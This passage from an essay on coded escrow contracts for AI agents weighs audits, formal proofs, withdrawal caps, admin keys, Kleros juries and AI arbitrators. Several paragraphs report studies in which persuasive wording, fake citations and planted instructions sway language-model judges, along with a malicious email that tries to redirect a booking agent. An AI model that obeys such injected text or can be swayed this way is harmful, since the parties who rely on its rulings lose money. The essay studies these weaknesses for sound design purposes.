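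Automatic payment also has a limit, which they acknowledge in passing. The contract pays only if it can verify that its conditions were met, so a bounty for a crime in the physical world needs an oracle, just as a parcel delivery does. The police can look for the people or systems that serve as that oracle. The danger is greater for crimes whose results a program can check. For instance, a contract could check a stolen file against a known hash, as one of the escrow designs for digital goods does.

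Agents may not need cryptocurrency at all. Marino and Juels note that Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Stripe and Google already offer ways for agents to pay through existing networks. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, see promise in cryptocurrency's low fees and in accounts that need no human owner, but they conclude that its supporters have yet to demonstrate an advantage over centralized payments. They also warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents" and call for research into which threats are realistic. Juels co-edited the survey, so it is not an independent assessment of his argument.

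### How far DeFi is a guide

A DeFi lending contract accepts calls from anyone, including anonymous attackers with flash loans, whereas a job under ERC-8183 names the three addresses that can decide its outcome. A stranger can trigger a refund after the deadline, but the money still goes to the client. If the contract checks its callers correctly, outsiders have far fewer ways to exploit it. The parties themselves have more opportunity, because each helps choose the terms, knows what the other needs and profits directly from a lenient reading. Naming an address also doesn't necessarily make its owner accountable, since the address may be only a new key.

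DeFi contracts mostly handle assets on the ledger, where a program can check every balance, but agents will often trade work or promises about conduct. Suppose the client in the example gives the provider confidential prices and the provider agrees to delete them afterwards. A program can confirm that the provider posted a deposit, but a hash cannot prove that the provider kept no copy. The games avoided this problem because every move was observed. For agreements like this, the disputes on Polymarket are a better guide than the exploits of Balancer or Cetus.

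DeFi projects also hold a lot of money in a few programs, which thousands of people use and attackers study for years. A contract that holds $100 for a single deal is rarely worth searching for flaws to exploit, but perhaps nobody except the parties would review it. Standards such as ERC-8183 attract both attackers and reviewers, because thousands of jobs can run on the same code. But the terms of each job are still written for one deal, in a text field that only the evaluator interprets.

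For small jobs, evaluators' mistakes could cost far more than exploits. At the rate estimated earlier for DeFi contracts, exploits would cost about 1.4 cents for every $100 held in escrow for a week. If an evaluator wrongly approves or rejects one in every hundred $100 jobs, the wronged parties' losses average $1 across all the jobs, about 70 times as much.

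## Safeguards and what each costs in commitment

An agent that is owed $100 under a coded contract can lose it to a flaw in the code or to a wrong decision about its work. Some safeguards, such as audits, only check the code and don't weaken the commitment. Others let somebody stop, change or decide a payment, which makes the commitment less firm because whoever has that power can usually block correct payments as well as wrong ones.

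### Audits

In the sample that ended in April 2022, attackers exploited a smaller share of audited projects than of unaudited ones. But an audit covers only certain parts of a project, as they were at the time of the audit.

Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) compiled *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, which *Wake 5* cites and which covers 135 incidents from the first half of 2026. They found earlier audits in 68 cases and none in 35, and could not tell whether there had been any in the other 32. For the 68, they checked whether any audit had covered the part that the attacker used.

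| Attacker's route | Incidents | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside every known audit | 46 | $681.0 million |
| Inside at least one audit | 20 | $35.2 million |
| Unclear | 2 | $5.1 million |

Even excluding Drift and Kelp, which dominate the losses, attack routes that the audits did not cover account for 72 percent of the money lost. In the 20 cases where an audit had probably covered the flawed part, the closest review was between 3 and 56 months old, with a median of 18 months. The dataset includes only projects that were attacked, so it cannot show how many thefts audits prevent. Two of its three authors work for ack3, which sells security reviews.

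Beyer found the same mismatch in 23,818 published audit findings, which hardly ever concern stolen keys or deceived staff. Of the 12 largest thefts from audited projects, nine had causes outside the usual scope of an audit. Hacken therefore recommends that audits also cover custody systems, bridges, oracles and suppliers, according to iProUP. But no code review could have prevented the Drift theft, which relied on misleading the signers. An audit gives nobody discretion over the money, since the auditor cannot move it.

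### Formal verification

Suppose one contract runs the delivery escrow for many buyers and sellers, so an error in one deal could pay out other people's money. Its developer wants to prove that no deal ever pays out more than its deposit. For each deal, let *d* be the amount deposited, *h* the amount the contract records as still held, and *p* the amount paid out. The developer proves that *h* + *p* = *d* at all times and that *h* is never negative.

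| | *d* | *h* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deposit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After *deposit* | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| After *confirm* or *refund* | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The equation holds at the start, when everything is zero. The function *deposit* works once per deal and adds 100 to both *d* and *h*. The functions *confirm* and *refund* run only if *h* is 100, and they set *h* to 0 before paying out 100. Each call therefore preserves the equation, so it holds after any number of calls in any order. Testing can miss a sequence of calls that fails, even after a million tries.

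In a machine-checked proof, the developer writes these steps in a formal language, and a small program checks that each one follows from the others, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof. If the programmer put the payment before the change to *h*, as in The DAO, the checker would reject the proof because *h* and *p* would both be 100 while the recipient's code was running, and *d* would be only 100.

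Suppose the programmer forgets to check who is calling *confirm*. The seller can then confirm his own delivery and collect 100 without shipping, but the proof still succeeds, because the deal held 100 and paid out 100. The developer could also prove that the seller gets paid only after the courier confirms, but only if someone thinks of that property. For the same reason, Certora's proof about Balancer didn't cover rounding. No property of this code can cover a cracked part, because the contract doesn't record the part's condition.

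*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes using such proofs to control what an AI agent does outside the blockchain. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which carries out an action only if the agent supplies a proof that the action complies with the agreement. In the paper's example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The hired agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock also holds a €300 fee.

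The Airlock blocks the agency's agent from booking a hotel that pays the agency a commission, because the agent cannot prove that the hotel has the required rating. It also blocks the agent from sending the passport elsewhere when a malicious email leads it to try. Once the agent proves that it has the bookings and the visa, it receives the fee without the family's approval, so the family cannot accept the work and withhold payment.

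Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the rules hold even if an agent is malicious, provided that the Airlock's software and its descriptions of the outside world are correct. A forged message granting the visa could presumably still release the fee, much as a false message emptied Kelp's escrow. They concede that enforcing the clauses "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing". And since no formula can decide whether a hotel suits a family, the parties choose an "expert" when they sign, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as true. This gives the expert some discretion, which nobody has under ordinary formal verification.

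### Caps, delays and pauses

A withdrawal cap limits how much money can leave a contract in a given time. If a contract holding $100 million caps withdrawals at $2 million an hour, and its team needs six hours to react, a thief can take at most $12 million in that time. By comparison, Balancer's attacker took $128 million in under 30 minutes.

A cap or a delay helps only if somebody uses the extra time. The DAO's 27-day wait is the clearest example of a delay that reduced a loss, since it left time to organize the fork. Beanstalk's 24-hour delay did not help, because nobody responded to the attacker's proposal in that time.

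People have often been too slow to use a pause function. Zhou and colleagues found that 87 of 183 victims up to April 2022 had one, but only 51 used it within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour. An automatic pause would react faster, but it could also shut out honest depositors during a panic. A withdrawal cap could delay them too. At $2 million an hour, they would need 50 hours to withdraw their full $100 million.

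The power to pause a contract gives whoever holds it discretion, unlike a cap or delay fixed in the code in advance. Someone who favours the buyer could pause the delivery escrow on day six, before the courier confirms, and restart it on day eight, when the buyer can claim her refund. The contract can prevent this by stopping the seven-day clock during a pause.

None of these limits would help with a cracked part, since the contract would still pay the normal amount to the normal recipient. Some small jobs, unlike the delivery of a single machine part, can be split up to limit the value at risk. A client who wants a report on ten suppliers could pay $10 for each supplier instead of $100 at the end, so that neither side ever has much more than $10 at stake.

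### Upgradable code and admin keys

When a contract loads its rules from another address, whoever holds the admin key can replace those rules. With such a key, The DAO's creators could have installed their corrected function before the attack.

But whoever can repair the contract can also break the promise, for instance by sending the seller's 100 to someone else. Attackers can also use this power, as they did at Bybit. Beyer reports that problems with upgrades and initial settings rose from about 4 percent of audit findings in 2022 to about 11 percent, which he links to the spread of upgradable contracts. Repairs can also go wrong, as AI agents' repairs often did in tests.

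A common compromise is to announce each change some days before it takes effect, so users who dislike it can withdraw. This works for a lending pool but not for the delivery escrow, where neither party can take the money out early. The escrow could instead require both parties to sign any change. They could then repair a flaw or agree on a rebate without giving power to an outsider, although either could demand payment for signing.

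### Juries of strangers

A jury can consider evidence that code cannot check. Kleros, which launched on Ethereum in 2018, is the best-known system of this kind. Prospective jurors deposit its token, PNK, in a court for a particular type of dispute. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a similar system for Solana, describes the process. Kleros draws jurors at random, with larger deposits improving their odds, and they vote in secret. Those who vote with the largest group earn fees and take the deposits of those who don't. Each appeal doubles the number of jurors and adds one, so a panel of 3 becomes 7, then 15, then 31. Someone who had to bribe two jurors at first would have to bribe 16 after three appeals.

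Its reported use is modest. Kleros (2026) counts 508 disputes in its Curation Court, which decides what belongs on various lists, including 235 in 2025. It also reports nearly 120 complaints from customers of the cryptocurrency exchange Lemon, nearly 15 cases for the Argentine city of Junín, and three in a pilot supported by the supreme court of Mendoza province. Kleros (2025) reports that the test version of its new court reached 100 cases in September 2025. A similar service, Aragon Court, had settled fewer than 50 disputes when *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) surveyed the field.

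Kleros also publishes a list of its most debated cases. Two concerned prediction markets from 2020 worth more than $2.5 million each. One asked whether Joe Biden would win the presidential election, and some traders argued that nobody could yet know the final result when the market closed. The other asked whether the United States would report 1,000 Covid deaths in a single day in early July, and the sources disagreed. The jurors ruled "yes" both times. In another case, they had to decide whether a man's photograph was "front-facing" if he was looking slightly to one side.

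Kleros was a party to one of these disputes. It had offered 50 ether to anyone who could get a picture of a cat onto a list of dog pictures. Somebody submitted a picture of an ambiguous animal in the snow, and it was accepted onto the list. Kleros refused to pay because its rules required the image to "clearly display" a cat. The two sides took the dispute to Kleros's own escrow service, and the submitter lost. The ruling may have been right, but the submitter had good reason to want a court unconnected to Kleros.

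Eidenmueller and Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, object that the system pays jurors to predict the majority rather than to find the right answer. In theory, jurors will converge on the truth because it is the natural answer. But they argue that if the truth were obvious, the parties would usually have settled, and that jurors can also converge on a shared prejudice or mistake. Kleros worries about jurors who vote without reading the evidence and is studying other ways to reward jurors.

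Measuring how often juries are wrong would help settle this argument, but *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) found no study of Kleros's error rate. Appeals to larger panels don't remove the need for such a study. If each juror independently has a 70 percent chance of being right, a panel of three is right 78 percent of the time and a panel of 15 is right 95 percent of the time. If a misleading photograph cuts each juror's chance to 40 percent, the panel of three is right 35 percent of the time and the panel of 15 only 21 percent.

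A jury would not have stopped the Balancer theft, because the money left before anyone could open a dispute. As long as the contract lets a jury choose only between the buyer and the seller, the jury has a lot of discretion over disputed cases but none over undisputed ones.

### AI arbitrators

A language model can also read an agreement and decide what the parties meant, at far lower cost than a human arbitrator. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that advanced models with access to public information closely matched UMA's final rulings on disputed Polymarket questions. This shows that models can predict the decisions of UMA's voters, but some of those decisions were doubtful.

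Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much such a judge depends on the quality of the parties' arguments. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model configurations acted as judges. The advocates were randomly assigned sides, so a judge that ignored argument quality would have picked each advocate about half the time. Instead, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time.

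Some of this influence is legitimate, because a judge should respond to good arguments and these cases had no agreed answer. But the order of the arguments should not matter. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order, the result changed in 11 percent of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58 percent with a small GPT-5 model, the least reliable configuration. That model had seemed hard to persuade in the main test, probably because it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

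The party whose agent argues better will therefore have an advantage. In a dispute over 100, raising the chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent adds 20 to a party's expected payout, so each side has a reason to pay for a better agent.

Parties can also cheat by manipulating the judge. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording often raised models' scores for flawed solutions, and that combining techniques strengthened the effect. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), fake citations changed about 30 percent of verdicts for every text-generating judge tested. Cruder tricks sometimes backfired. When the researchers planted instructions to the judge in an answer, Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6 to 88.1 percent, apparently because it treated the instructions as evidence against the answer.

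The choice of model matters even when nobody cheats. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, by three people who help run Kleros, describes a test on 99 customer complaints against Lemon. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human jurors. The next version, Opus 4.8, changed 11 rulings, ten of them in the company's favour. In one, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022. Opus 4.7 found that the charge looked like fraud, while Opus 4.8 ruled that the customer had not proved fraud.

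Parties can name an exact version of the judge in their contract, but the maker may withdraw that version. Suttle and Lillis had to replace one of their judges between experiments for this reason. A contract that runs for years would need a rule for choosing a successor, and whoever applies that rule could influence later rulings.

Using several judges helps. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which attackers got past individual defences 32 to 67 percent of the time, but succeeded only 10 to 19 percent of the time against committees of seven different models. An appeal to the same model is less useful because it may repeat its mistake. A contract could at least require two rulings, with the arguments in opposite order, and send the case to a person if they differ. With Gemini as the judge, about one in nine cases would go to a person if they were as hard as those in the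 study. Even a consistent panel can be wrong if the evidence is false, for example if the buyer sends a photograph of somebody else's cracked part.

### The delivery escrow at three points on the scale

This scale ranks all these safeguards by how much someone can change the result after the parties have signed. A, B and C mark three versions of the delivery escrow.

```
FIXED CODE                                            FULL DISCRETION

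audit, proof     cap, delay     pause     arbitrator        admin key
     A                                        B                 C
```

In version A, the contract pays the seller 100 when the courier confirms delivery. In version B, it pays him 60 at that point and holds back 40 for three days. If the buyer doesn't complain, the seller gets the rest. If she does, a named arbitrator divides the 40 between them but cannot take back the 60 or pay anyone else. The buyer has to pay a fee if her complaint fails, since otherwise she would always complain. In version C, whoever holds the admin key can do anything with the money.

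| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The part arrives cracked | Buyer loses 40, seller gains 30 | With a rebate of 35, each loses 5 | Keyholder decides |
| Someone finds a flaw in the code | Nobody can repair it | Nobody can repair it | Keyholder can repair it |
| Most that a corrupt arbitrator or keyholder can take from the seller | 0 | 40 | 100 |

The limit of 40 greatly reduces what the seller can lose to a corrupt arbitrator. If the arbitrator gives the full 40 to the buyer, the seller has received 60 for a part worth 70 to him and loses 10. If the chance of that is *q*, his expected gain is 30(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 30 − 40*q*, so he should ship if *q* is below 75 percent. In version C he could lose 70, so he should ship only if *q* is below 30 percent. In all three versions he also depends on the courier.

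Version B is a hybrid contract, in which code handles the routine steps and a person or model handles the exceptions. *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution* (2026) argues for such contracts in disputes across borders or between people who use pseudonyms. The code already holds the money, so the winner doesn't need a separate procedure to enforce the ruling. Most deals would never reach the arbitrator, if Polymarket's low rate of disputes is any guide.

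The main objection is that attackers will concentrate on the arbitrator. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes an AI judge whose rulings people can challenge by putting up a deposit, and acknowledges that the judge "remains a centralized point of failure". Corrupting the arbitrator in a single trade is worth at most $40. But if 10,000 escrows of $100 all name the same model, wording that reliably sways it could be worth up to $400,000, and a dishonest party could test the model in private until it found such wording.

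The contract could instead draw the arbitrators at random from a varied pool after a dispute begins, as Kleros does with its jurors. Nobody would know in advance whom to bribe or which model to practise on, but the parties would also sign without knowing who might judge them.
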